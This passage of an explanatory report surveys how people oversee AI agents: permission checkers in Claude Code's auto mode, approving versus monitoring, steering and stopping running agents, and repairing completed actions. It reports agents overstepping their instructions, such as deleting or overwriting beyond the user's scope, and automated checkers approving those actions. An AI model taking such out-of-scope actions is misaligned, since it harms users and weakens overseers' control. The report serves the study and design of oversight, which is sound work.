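The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools, so the agent can't talk the checker into approving something. On the 10,000 real actions mentioned earlier, the second review cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it raised the share that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

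In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy a code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

Auto mode began as an optional research preview, announced in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, with some exceptions, such as organisations using the settings for US health-privacy law. Users can return to manual approval or write rules that always trigger a prompt. The documentation warns that auto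 mode doesn't guarantee safety. It also says that auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask for clarification, so users lose some of its questions as well as the approval prompts.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and 2.4% of those in auto mode did. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode overall.

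### When the request leaves out the limits

The 89% catch rate is for commands that were clearly dangerous. Other actions are wrong only because of something the user knows, such as deleting old files that belong to a colleague rather than the user.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automated checkers in three coding agents on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Many of the requests didn't say exactly what the agent could act on. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 actions that went outside the permitted limits, or 54%. The checkers in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 93% and 80% of such actions. Claude Code's checker also blocked 37% of the permitted actions, so it barely distinguished permitted actions from those outside the limits.

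Of the 143 forbidden actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that was not in the request or anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating the limits, for example that the agent could delete only files belonging to a particular person and project. When the checkers reviewed the same actions again, Claude Code's checker approved 8% of the forbidden ones, and the other two approved between 20% and 26%. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

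The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, and 24 actions is a small sample. The added sentences also came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions might not be. But the improvement shows that users may help most by stating the limits before the agent starts. Anthropic's testers could not show how much a user's knowledge of the project helps, because they were working in somebody else's. A developer who recognised a colleague's files could have stopped an action that the checker had no basis for flagging.

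### From approving each step to watching

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and interrupting when necessary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this among Claude Code users in late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with around 750. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, while users with around ten sessions did so in 5%. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

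Anthropic infers that users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and surveys partly support it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Salerno and colleagues found that 69.2% interrupted, redirected or stopped their agents.

The usage data can't show that experienced users are more attentive, though. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Once they turn the prompts off, interrupting is the only way to stop it, so interruptions may rise even if they pay less attention. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, where more goes wrong.

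Anthropic reports the two trends as separate averages, so they may partly reflect different people. Some users may approve everything automatically without looking, while others watch closely and interrupt often. How much individual users changed is also uncertain. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user who may have worked differently from the start.

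The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The agent may have done nothing wrong in those turns, or the user may not have been watching. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how many mistakes the agent made and how many the user noticed.

Watching an agent is easy when turns are short, but few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes in case something goes wrong. The median turn in Anthropic's data lasted about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from 25 minutes or slightly less in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

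Independent data suggests that most correction happens after the agent stops. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) analysed almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns but objected to the agent's work in another 45.7%, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure. Reviewing finished work is a reasonable way to supervise code, which a developer can test before using, but it is less useful for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending emails.

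Users may also interrupt an agent that is doing what they asked because they have changed their minds. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Only 5% were to change the requirements. If that share applies to both new and experienced users, new users interrupted to change the task in roughly one turn in 400, and experienced users in roughly one in 220. Changes of mind are probably more common, because a user can also wait for the agent to finish before asking for something different.

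## In what sense are these designs still turn-based?

Zhai and colleagues argue that interrupts, suggest-then-execute supervision and shared workspaces all leave the same problem unsolved. They call it the transactional assumption: the user submits a request, the agent works in a closed loop, and the user regains control only when the agent finishes or fails. Their argument has four premises:

1. All current agents treat a task as a closed transaction.
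2. The longer a task lasts, the more likely the user's aims are to change before it ends.
3. A user whose aims change must either wait for a result that may be wrong, or interrupt the agent and lose all progress.
4. LangGraph, CowPilot and Co-Gym don't escape this, because their agents either pause for the person or alternate with them.

They propose replacing this with a channel that stays open throughout the run. The user could send a revision at any moment without stopping the agent, and the agent would adjust both its plan and its completed work.

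### Is a run a closed transaction?

Zhai and colleagues use the word "transaction" loosely, for a run that the user can't influence. The word comes from databases, where a transaction either takes full effect or, if something stops it halfway, leaves no trace. An agent's run can leave effects behind when it is stopped halfway. If our dinner host stops the agent after the proposal has gone out, twelve people still have the email.

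In that looser sense, the first premise is true of many agents, including the simplest, which receive the user's instructions once, at the start. But it was never true of all agents. Zhai and colleagues cite Claude Code as an example of the systems they mean, but its users can interrupt it, and sometimes do. *CohortFlow* (2026), which describes an agent that helps medical researchers select groups of patients, counts CowPilot among several systems that have "moved beyond transactional agent interaction". *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that delivers a user's new message to a running agent at its next safe decision point.

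### How often do aims change?

The second premise is plausible, though the best available figures support it only moderately. In Anthropic's sample, 5% of interruptions changed the requirements, but this probably undercounts revisions as Zhai and colleagues define them, because they include forgotten constraints. Some of the 32% of interruptions that supplied missing context or corrections would therefore qualify, so the share is somewhere between 5% and 37%. Another 7% came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as running a test, and a better way to send messages wouldn't have helped them much.

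Anthropic also found that users interrupt more often on complex tasks, which fits the premise. But better agents may need less intervention. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Neither finding separates changes of mind from corrections of the agent's mistakes, so we can't tell whether longer tasks bring more changes of mind.

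### Must the user wait or lose everything?

LangChain calls it "double texting" when a user sends a second message before the agent has finished with the first. LangChain's *Double texting* lists four ways to handle it:

- "Enqueue", the default, finishes the current run before the agent reads the new message.
- "Reject" refuses the new message while the agent is working.
- "Interrupt" stops the run, keeps the progress so far, adds the new message and continues.
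- "Rollback" stops the run, discards all its progress and starts again with the new message.

The choice Zhai and colleagues describe is between "enqueue" and "rollback". "Enqueue" is the default, so the user has to wait unless the developer changes the setting. A third option, "interrupt", lets the user's message stop the run. Unlike the `interrupt()` function, it doesn't require the developer to plan the pause, but the developer does have to deal with any tool call that the message cuts off halfway.

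These options are part of LangSmith Deployment, LangChain's platform for running agents, and are not in open-source LangGraph. But open-source LangGraph can also keep earlier work, because it saves checkpoints. An application can return to a checkpoint, change the saved state and continue on a new branch. According to LangChain's *Use time travel*, the steps before the checkpoint don't run again. If the host switches to a barbecue after the agent has collected everyone's dietary requirements, the new branch can start with those requirements.

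So interrupting a LangGraph agent doesn't lose all its progress. In one of Zhai and colleagues' own experiments, a policy modelled on LangGraph's interrupts discarded an average of 0.74 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 when the agent started over. Their version also reversed some of the agent's actions, which LangGraph doesn't do by itself, so the result shows how much work such a policy can save but not how well LangGraph performs. Pausing CowPilot doesn't lose progress either, since the web page and the agent's history stay as they were.

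The criticism is stronger for the agent's effects on the outside world. Returning to a checkpoint restores the agent's records but can't withdraw an email already sent. LangChain warns that steps after the checkpoint run again, including calls to outside services. If the host returns to a checkpoint from before the proposal went out, the team may receive a barbecue invitation as well as the Italian one, with no explanation of which is correct. "Rollback" makes this worse because, according to LangChain's *Rollback Concurrent*, it deletes the first run from the database completely, so the new run starts without the old run's record of any emails it sent.

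### Do the person and the agent alternate?

The fourth premise fits two of the three frameworks. A LangGraph agent that calls `interrupt()` does nothing until the person replies. Huq and colleagues describe the person and the agent in CowPilot as acting "alternately", and their formal description allows one action per step, from either the person or the agent. Shao and colleagues also classify CowPilot as turn-taking. The user can take over at any time, but the agent stops acting when they do.

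Co-Gym is not turn-based. Shao and colleagues had to build a separate version to make the person and the agent take turns. In a June 2026 talk, Shao said that the two can work on the task simultaneously. She also described an early failure in which each waited for the other. Co-Gym sends a notification after a period of inactivity to break this deadlock.

Co-Gym's agent still reads its messages one at a time. In the released code, *base_node.py* passes messages between the user, the agent and the environment, and it takes the next message only when it has finished handling the last. If the host writes "barbecue instead" while the agent is composing an email about the Italian restaurant, the agent sends the email before it reads the host's message.

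Zhai and colleagues' program works in much the same way. It checks for new messages after each event, meaning each piece of reasoning, action or observation. By this description, it could read the host's message after the agent has thought about the email but before the agent sends it, whereas Co-Gym's best agent may make up to three model calls before it reads the message. This is an advantage only in how often the agent checks. The main tests don't measure the value of checking more often, because the program always delivered the revision immediately after a completed action and never while the agent was thinking.

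Checking can be much more frequent than that. *Interaction Models*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, similarly points out that in a conversation, an ordinary model takes in nothing new while it is generating a reply. The company's own model alternates between processing 200 milliseconds of input and generating 200 milliseconds of output, so it can listen to someone while it speaks to them. A second model works in the background on anything that needs longer reasoning or tools.

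Thinking Machines calls these 200-millisecond slices "micro-turns". The name fits because even this model receives everything as one sequence, with input and output interleaved. Whether a design counts as turn-based therefore depends partly on how long a new message has to wait before it can affect the agent. In conversation, 200 milliseconds feels like no wait at all, unlike forty minutes. In the dinner example, what the agent does during the wait matters more than how long the wait is. A minute's delay is harmless if the agent is comparing menus, but ten seconds is too long if it pays the deposit in that time.

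### Four separate properties

Much of the disagreement comes from using "turn-based" to mean several different things. For example, a design can let the user speak at any time but still make the agent wait for answers. Even when both sides can act freely, old mistakes can remain in place. The table separates four properties.

| Design | Who can start an intervention? | Must the agent wait for the person? | Can both act on the environment in the same period? | Does the design repair finished work after a revision? |
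|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph's `interrupt()` | The agent's program | Yes, until they answer | No | No |
| CowPilot | The person | Up to five seconds per step, or until they resume it | No | No |
| Co-Gym | Either | No, but it can choose to | Yes | No |
| Zhai and colleagues' proposal | The person | No | No | Yes, where possible |

These designs differ in who can start an intervention and when. With `interrupt()`, a user who wants to change something between two of the developer's planned pauses has to wait for the next one, unless the application provides another way to stop the run. A CowPilot user can step in at any point, but the agent has no action for asking the user a question. In Co-Gym, either the user or the agent can send a message first. Zhai and colleagues focus on revisions from the user. Their agent shows its work as it goes, but their model has no separate event for a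 question from the agent, though a developer could add one as a tool.

These designs differ in when the agent waits for the user. LangGraph's agent can't continue without an answer, while CowPilot's continues after a countdown unless the user has paused it. Co-Gym's agent waits only when it chooses to. The agent in Zhai and colleagues' design never waits for the user, though when a revision arrives, it pauses its ordinary work to decide what to change.

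**Acting in the same period.** The host can phone the restaurant while the agent works, whichever design it uses. Of the four designs, only Co-Gym lets the user and the agent change a shared workspace at the same time and notifies the agent of the user's changes. In LangGraph, the user can make changes while the agent is paused. CowPilot's user and agent share a browser but take turns controlling it.

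Zhai and colleagues' own proposal also lacks this property, so Co-Gym goes further here than its critics' design. Their user can send messages but cannot act on the environment, and their formal model defines the state of the world by the changes the agent has made. If the host cancelled the restaurant booking themselves, the agent would find out only if it happened to check.

**Repairing finished work.** An agent with a "no" in the last column may still correct its old work. A capable model that learns about the barbecue may decide to cancel the table and email the team. But in LangGraph, CowPilot and Co-Gym, this depends on the model thinking of it, or on the developer or user arranging it. CowPilot's record of the user's corrections, for example, helps the agent choose its next step but doesn't make it go back over earlier ones. Zhai and colleagues' program looks for completed actions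 that conflict with the revision, then undoes or makes up for them. The table includes "where possible" because some actions can't be undone, such as a payment that has already settled.

### What survives of the charge

None of the three frameworks repairs completed work by itself, and Zhai and colleagues are right to see this as a serious gap. But taking turns isn't the cause, because Co-Gym has the gap without enforcing turns, and an ordinary chat agent can repair a mistake while working in strict turns. For example, if the host writes "barbecue instead" after the agent has finished, the agent can use its next turn to cancel the restaurant and send a correction.

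Turns do affect how much there is to repair. Suppose an agent sends an email or makes a booking every ten minutes for an hour, and the user changes their mind after 25 minutes. If the agent reads the revision straight away, it has two actions to reconsider, rather than the six it would have if it read the revision only at the end. Faster delivery can't prevent the first two actions because the agent took them before the user changed their mind.

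### The case for taking turns

Turns make it easier to say who is responsible for what. If only one party can act at a time, whoever's turn it was made the change. Co-Gym labels each action with who took it, but that doesn't settle who was responsible for the result. Shao acknowledged that the original paper's framework couldn't separate the person's contribution from the agent's, and that some of the improvement might come from people doing much of the work, although her group has since addressed this. Blame can be just as hard to divide. For example, the agent might book a table for twelve because the user typed "twelve" in the plan, when the user expected the agent to check the replies first. The log would show who typed the number and who made the booking, but not whose job it was to check.

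A pause also keeps the agent's proposal the same while the person reviews it. A host who reads a plan while the agent is rewriting it may approve a restaurant that the agent has just replaced. Even with a pause, the proposal can go out of date if circumstances change before the host finishes reading. Taking turns also prevents conflicting edits, like those that discouraged designers from helping the Figma agent while it worked.

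An agent that stops to ask can also get information that the user would never have volunteered. An open channel doesn't help a user who isn't watching and doesn't know there is a decision to make. Anthropic found that on complex tasks, Claude Code paused for clarification more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped by itself, it was offering the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time. However, Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

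Some models may work better in long turns. Thinking Machines quotes the documentation for an unnamed leading model, according to which some users found the model too slow to work with interactively, and long autonomous runs made better use of its coding ability. Thinking Machines blames this on AI companies' neglect of interaction. That may be right, but a developer using today's models could reasonably decide to let them work undisturbed.

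A developer can combine arrangements within a task. The host and the agent could edit the plan freely, but the agent would have to pause before doing anything it can't undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 500 tool calls would pause four times. The estimate relies on Claude's own classification, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where most changes are easy to reverse. An agent that mostly emails people and pays deposits would have to pause much more often.

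## How does a message reach an agent that is already working?

Suppose the dinner host types "barbecue instead" while the agent is busy. The language model can only use text that the surrounding program has put into its context, so the message has no effect until the program adds it, even if the host's screen already shows it as sent. The program might deliver it after the task ends, between steps, while a tool is running, or while the model is reasoning. Earlier delivery generally needs more complex software.

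### After the whole task

The simplest program checks for new messages only when a run is over. LangChain's default policy for double texting, "enqueue", works this way, and it handles waiting messages in the order they arrived, according to LangChain's *Enqueue concurrent*. Suppose the agent is booking an Italian restaurant when the host writes "barbecue instead" and, a minute later, "no, keep the Italian". The agent finishes the booking, then arranges a barbecue in a second run, and only then reads that the host no longer wants one.

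Under "reject", the new run fails with an error and the original continues to the end, according to LangChain's *Reject concurrent*. The application can immediately detect from the error that the message didn't get through, and then offer the host a stop button. The other two policies, "interrupt" and "rollback", deliver the message sooner because they stop the original run first.

### Between steps

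A program can also check for messages each time a tool returns its result. It is about to send the model more text anyway, so it can add the host's message to that text. This needs no special ability from the model and is usually much faster than waiting for the agent to finish, though how much faster depends on how long each step takes.

Suppose a run has steps of lengths s₁, s₂ and so on, and the message arrives at a random moment. The chance that it arrives during a particular step is that step's share of the total time, sᵢ / Σs. On average, half of that step is still to come, so the wait is sᵢ / 2. Multiplying the two and adding up over all the steps gives

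average wait = Σs² / (2Σs) = E[s²] / (2E[s]),

where E[s] is the mean step length and E[s²] is the mean of the squared lengths.

If every step takes 10 seconds, the average wait is 5 seconds. Now suppose that nine steps take 10 seconds each and one takes ten minutes. The average wait is

(9 × 10² + 600²) / (2 × 690) ≈ 262 seconds,

or about 4.4 minutes. It is tempting to take half the mean step, which is only about 35 seconds. But the long step fills 87% of the run, so that is where the message will probably arrive.

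If the program read messages only at the end of this run, the average wait would be half the run, or 5 minutes 45 seconds. Checking for messages between steps therefore saves less than a minute and a half. Splitting the long step into ten one-minute steps would cut the average wait to 27 seconds.

People often write in response to something the agent has just displayed, so their messages arrive early in the next step, rather than at random, and wait for most of it. The formula ignores this timing, and it also ignores what the agent does while the message waits.

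A single step can include many actions. If the agent writes a script that emails all twelve guests, running the script is one tool call, so a message that arrives after the first email is sent won't reach the model until all twelve have gone out.

### Steering Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both let users send messages to a running agent. In their documentation, a "turn" is one request and all the agent's work on it, so a message delivered within the current turn reaches the agent before it finishes.

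According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, if the user sends a message while Claude is running tools, Claude Code holds it until those tool calls finish and then passes it on within the same turn. Messages still waiting when the turn ends are sent in the order the user typed them. Waiting messages stay grey on the screen until Claude starts responding to them, and the user can press the up arrow to take them back before Claude reads them.

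In Codex, pressing Enter adds a message to the current turn and pressing Tab saves it for the next one, according to the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*. The distinction is useful because a correction such as "nowhere with stairs" should change the search under way, while a follow-up such as "then draft a thank-you note" can wait.

| What the user presses | When the model gets the message | What happens to the current work |
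|---|---|---|
| Enter in Claude Code | When the current tool calls finish | It continues |
| Ctrl+Enter in Claude Code | Straight away | It moves to the background if it can, and otherwise Claude Code interrupts the turn |
| Esc in Claude Code | Straight away, if a message is already waiting | Claude Code interrupts the turn |
| Enter in Codex | During the current turn | The turn continues with the new instructions |
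| Tab in Codex | In the next turn | It continues |

Developers can build the same ability into their own applications. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* describes how this works for the GPT-6 models, over a connection that stays open in both directions:

1. The application sends the user's message, along with the ID of the response that the model is writing.
2. OpenAI's server replies that it has accepted the message, which means only that the message is in a queue.
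3. The server lets the model finish its current piece of output, such as a tool request. It also waits for any tools already running on OpenAI's own machines.
4. The server starts a new response that includes the message. If it had to cut the old response short, it marks it as incomplete because of steering.

An application that shows "accepted" as "received" could therefore mislead the user. The queue also exists only on that connection, so the message may disappear if the host's connection drops. OpenAI tells developers to keep their own record and compare it with the history before resending anything.

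The message can also get stuck behind an approval prompt. If the model needs a tool result or an approval from the application, the server holds the message in the queue until the application responds. Suppose the host sees "Pay the £120 deposit?" and types "barbecue instead" without pressing either button. The host probably thinks this refuses the payment, but the model hasn't received the message and the prompt is still open. If the host then clicks "approve" to clear the screen, the application may pay the deposit before the message reaches the model. A careful developer would cancel any open approval request when a new message arrives, or at least ask the host again.

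Sometimes the host only wants to know whether the invitations have gone out. Claude Code's `/btw` command answers such side questions while the main work continues, using only what is already in the conversation and no tools. Neither the question nor the answer enters the conversation's history, so they don't distract the agent from its main task. For the same reason, a hint such as "shouldn't this be a barbecue?" would get a reply but wouldn't change the dinner.

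Codex has a similar command, `/side`, which opens a temporary copy of the conversation. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* says that the screen keeps showing the main task's status while the copy is open. Both commands let users check on an agent that has stopped sending updates.

### Stop messages and stop signals

A user can try to stop a working agent by sending a text message, such as "stop deleting those", or a stop signal. The message works only if the program running the model delivers it in time and the model then interprets it correctly and follows it. The signal goes to the program itself, which ends the run regardless of the model's output.

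OpenAI's *Codex App Server* documents the interface through which other programs control Codex. In that interface, `turn/steer` adds the user's text to the current turn, while `turn/interrupt` asks the server to cancel the turn. A "stop" button could be connected to either command, and the user couldn't tell which by looking at it.

The difference matters most while a tool is running. Suppose the host asks Claude Code to tidy a mailbox, and Claude runs a script that deletes one email per second for ten minutes. Halfway through, the host notices that the script is deleting the guests' replies. If the host types "stop" and presses Enter, Claude doesn't read the message until the script has finished and deleted another 300 emails.

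In Claude Code, Ctrl+Enter delivers a message immediately by moving the running script to the background. Claude can then read "stop", but the script keeps deleting emails until somebody stops it separately. To stop the model's turn, the host has to press Esc. If the host had already queued another message, such as "also book a taxi", Claude Code sends it immediately after the interruption, giving the agent a new request to work on.

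Programs that an agent starts in the background may need a separate stop signal. Claude Code lists them under `/tasks`, where the user can end them, and Codex has a `/stop` command that ends all background terminals in the session. A user in a hurry could easily stop the model and forget about the script it started.

A stop signal has a drawback too, because it can cut off a job halfway and leave six guests with an invitation and six without. An agent that receives a message instead could finish the batch or write down where it got to. Neither a signal nor a message can recall a payment request that has already reached the bank. For a change of plan, a message is usually better because the agent should keep working. When the agent is doing damage, the host should send the signal first and explain afterwards.

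That is possible only if the host can reach the signal. People who control an agent through a chat app may only be able to send it messages. The developer could make the program check each message for the word "stop" and pause the run before the message reaches the model. This would sometimes cause a needless pause, for example on "stop at the park office on the way", but that is a small nuisance compared with a lost mailbox. By Horvitz's rule, the program should therefore pause even when the host's meaning isn't very clear.

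### While a tool is running

Given the waiting-time formula, another possible remedy is to let the model keep working while slow tools run. OpenAI's *Async tool calling* describes how to do this with GPT-6 Astra and later models. The developer marks a tool as asynchronous. When the model calls it, the application starts the job and the model carries on with something else. Once the result is ready, the application sends it to the model with the ID of the original call, so the model can match it to the request.

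Suppose the ten-minute step in the ten-step example is a search for barbecue pitches that the agent can run in the background. If only ten-second steps remain in the foreground, the average wait for a message drops from 4.4 minutes to 5 seconds.

This works only while the agent has something else to do. OpenAI suggests giving the agent a separate "wait" tool for when it needs the search results, and calling that tool pauses the model. A steering message sent during the pause would have to queue behind the wait, because the server is again waiting for a tool result from the application. However, the developer writes the wait tool, so they could make it return early whenever the user sends a message.

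The application can also treat a question to the user as an asynchronous tool. For example, the agent could ask which Sam is coming to dinner and compare menus until the answer arrives. OpenAI advises developers to instruct the model to wait before any step that depends on the answer. That instruction is enough for a question about Sam, but permission to pay a deposit still calls for an interrupt inside the payment tool.

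### Before the user has finished speaking

In the designs described so far, the user finishes a message before the program delivers it. Voice assistants have reason to start earlier, since even a short pause feels awkward in conversation. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang et al., 2026) describes an agent that starts working while the user is still talking. The program passes the request to the model a few words at a time. When more words or a tool result arrive, the program stops the model mid-sentence, adds the new text and lets the model continue.

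At each step, the model reasons and then calls a tool, pauses for more information or gives its final answer. Every tool call has a number, so the model can remove a call or replace it by issuing another with the same number. The developers sort the tools by hand according to whether they only read information or change something, such as by sending a message. Tools that only read can run immediately, but the others have to wait until the user has finished the request and the model has finished editing its plan. Computer processors similarly hold back changes to memory that depend on a guess until they know the guess was right.

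Suppose the host says, "Book the Italian place for twelve, actually no, find a barbecue pitch." The exchange might go like this:

```
host has said                    agent does
"Book the Italian place"         1. look up free tables       (runs now)
"for twelve"                     2. book a table for twelve   (held back)
"actually no, find a             remove 2
 barbecue pitch"                 3. search for pitches        (runs now)
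host stops speaking              nothing is left to book
```

The agent wastes one search but never books the table.

Hooper and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several searches, and TinyAgent, a set of personal-assistant tasks. They used OpenAI's voice interface with examples in the prompt, and also trained two small open models. The training included wrong early calls that the model later had to correct. A third test used 177 requests that people had spoken aloud, including their hesitations and changes of mind. The table compares the speculative agent with an ordinary one that waits for the full request. For the small models, the ordinary agent was also trained.

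| Model | Test | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, speculative | Delay, ordinary | Delay, speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime | HotpotQA | 71.6% | 71.0% | 4.5 s | 3.6 s |
| OpenAI Realtime | TinyAgent | 54.9% | 53.2% | 7.6 s | 4.4 s |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HotpotQA | 68.6% | 67.5% | 2.7 s | 1.2 s |
| Qwen2.5 3B | TinyAgent | 65.6% | 62.1% | 4.1 s | 2.5 s |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HotpotQA | 70.4% | 68.7% | 2.3 s | 1.1 s |
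| Llama 3.2 3B | TinyAgent | 66.8% | 65.2% | 5.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Natural speech | 22.0% | 13.6% | 9.3 s | 14.3 s |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Natural speech | 19.2% | 15.3% | 5.6 s | 9.3 s |

On the first two tests, the speculative agent saved about one to three seconds and lost a little accuracy. On natural speech, it was slower and less accurate. The small models sometimes got stuck repeating the same action. The natural-speech test is the most relevant here because it is the only one with real people changing their minds. But its delays are averaged over only ten requests, and the researchers didn't try the stronger OpenAI model on it.

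Small models also needed training designed for this way of working. With ordinary training, Qwen's accuracy as a speculative agent was 33.4% on HotpotQA and 14.3% on TinyAgent.

Holding back actions protects the host only until the end of the request. Once the host stops speaking and the model settles its plan, the booking goes ahead, so a change of mind two minutes later comes too late to prevent it. A developer could hold back certain actions for longer, but then someone else might take the table.

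### While the model is reasoning

A model that has to stop to receive new text still does only one thing at a time. Full-duplex systems can listen, think and speak at the same time. Thinking Machines specially trained one such model, which works in 200-millisecond slices. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) ask whether ordinary models can do something similar without extra training. Their system, AsyncLLM, runs several copies of the same model at once. Each copy carries out its own routine and can see what the others are writing.

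Suppose one routine reasons about the dinner while another keeps the host informed. If they communicated by sending each other text, the second routine would have to process the first one's notes again every time they changed. AsyncLLM avoids this by letting the routines share the working memory that the graphics processor keeps while a model reads and writes. It divides this memory into blocks. Each routine writes to its own block and has a "view", which lists the blocks it can see and their order:

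```
block A: the host's request
block B: private reasoning
block C: progress report to the host

reasoning routine    sees A, B       writes to B
reporting routine    sees A, B, C    writes to C
```

A fourth block could hold new messages. If the reasoning routine's view included that block, the model could take "barbecue instead" into account from the next token it wrote, without finishing its train of thought first.

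The same block may come second in one view and third in another, which causes a technical problem because the model's memory also records where each token stands. Many models do this by rotating the vectors that represent tokens. Let q be the vector with which a new token at position i searches the memory, k the stored vector of an earlier token at position j, and ρ the rotation. The model compares the two by their dot product, which depends only on the distance between them:

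⟨ρ(q, i), ρ(k, j)⟩ = ⟨ρ(q, i − j), k⟩.

AsyncLLM can therefore leave the stored blocks as they are and rotate only the new token's vector to suit each view.

Some newer models also keep a fixed-size running summary, S, which changes with every token. For these models, AsyncLLM stores each block's effect on S as two matrices, A and B, so that reading the block turns S into SA + B. If another view orders the blocks differently, AsyncLLM applies the same matrices in that order instead of processing the text again.

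When two routines write while reading each other's output, the resulting memory doesn't match any text that a model could have read from start to finish. There is no guarantee that the model can interpret this memory, so Yakushev and colleagues tested whether it could. They used Qwen models, which are open and gave them access to the memory.

The first experiment gave a model an incomplete maths problem and supplied the missing detail while it was reasoning. The model could use the detail, but less reliably the later it came. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced a misleading picture with the correct one partway through. Accuracy fell faster in this experiment, partly because the model had sometimes already answered.

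They also had agents watch a running computer system's logs for faults such as memory leaks, in 34 tasks. With the larger model they report for this test, an agent that read the whole log before answering got 21 right. An agent that could answer early but alternated between reading and reasoning got 16. AsyncLLM got 19 and answered after seeing 55% of the log on average. It needed 3,837 passes through the model, compared with 8,452 for the agent that read everything. Each pass served about two routines at once, so AsyncLLM reduced time more than total computing. With so few tasks, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the gain in speed is substantial.

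These results depended on careful prompting. The larger model needed an extra paragraph telling it to consider only resource-use problems. Without that paragraph, it spent so long reasoning about other things that it fell behind the logs, and its accuracy dropped below 10%. Yakushev and colleagues also let models write their own routines for two scenarios in the video game *Doom*. This worked well in one scenario and badly in the other, and they describe the ability as not yet reliable.

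In the main *Doom* experiment, one routine planned and a faster one chose the moves. The agent reacted much sooner than one that had to finish reasoning before each move, and it still benefited from the planning. But this arrangement creates a new risk for oversight because, as Yakushev and colleagues acknowledge, a fast routine may take a harmful action before a slower one can intervene. If a dinner agent worked this way, its planning routine could read "barbecue instead" within a fraction of a second while another routine was paying the deposit. The developer would still need to hold back the payment until the planning routine had caught up.

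## How can an agent change course after it has already acted?

If "barbecue instead" reaches the agent after it has emailed the Italian plan to the team and booked a table, the agent has to repair its earlier work as well as change what it does next. Zhai and colleagues propose a theory of such repairs and an algorithm for making them, the Revision Absorber.

One approach treats a run as a stream of events, including the user's revisions, and divides its state into two parts. The epistemic state, E, is the agent's context, which the program can always rewind by deleting text. The world state, W, is everything the agent has changed outside its context. Rewinding E does not undo the changes in W, so how hard it is to change course depends mostly on W.

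### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what it takes to undo their effect on the world.

| Class | Meaning | Dinner example | Repair if a revision conflicts with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, "idempotent" | It doesn't change the world | Searching for restaurants | None |
| R, reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a draft plan | Delete the draft |
| K, compensable | Nothing undoes it exactly, but another action can make up for it | Emailing the plan to the team | Send a correction |
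| X, irreversible | No compensation exists, or it costs too much | Paying a non-refundable deposit | None is possible |

The idea of compensation comes from databases, as Zhai and colleagues acknowledge. A long transaction can delay shorter ones by locking the records it needs. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting the long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, with other work allowed in between. The database then guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions offset the effects of the part that ran. Sagas use compensation after a failure, but an agent uses it here because the user wants something else.

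"Read-only" would be a safer name for class I than "idempotent", because an action that is safe to repeat can still have an effect the first time. Setting the party size to eleven is idempotent, but it changes the booking. A payment with an idempotency key is also idempotent, but it takes £120 from the user's account. A developer who took the label literally could put that payment in class I, and the Revision Absorber would then never try to refund it.

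The class of an action can also change with time, which a fixed label for each tool would not reflect. Many restaurants let people cancel for free until the day before, so a booking that is free to cancel on Monday may be expensive to cancel on Thursday.

### What follows from the classes

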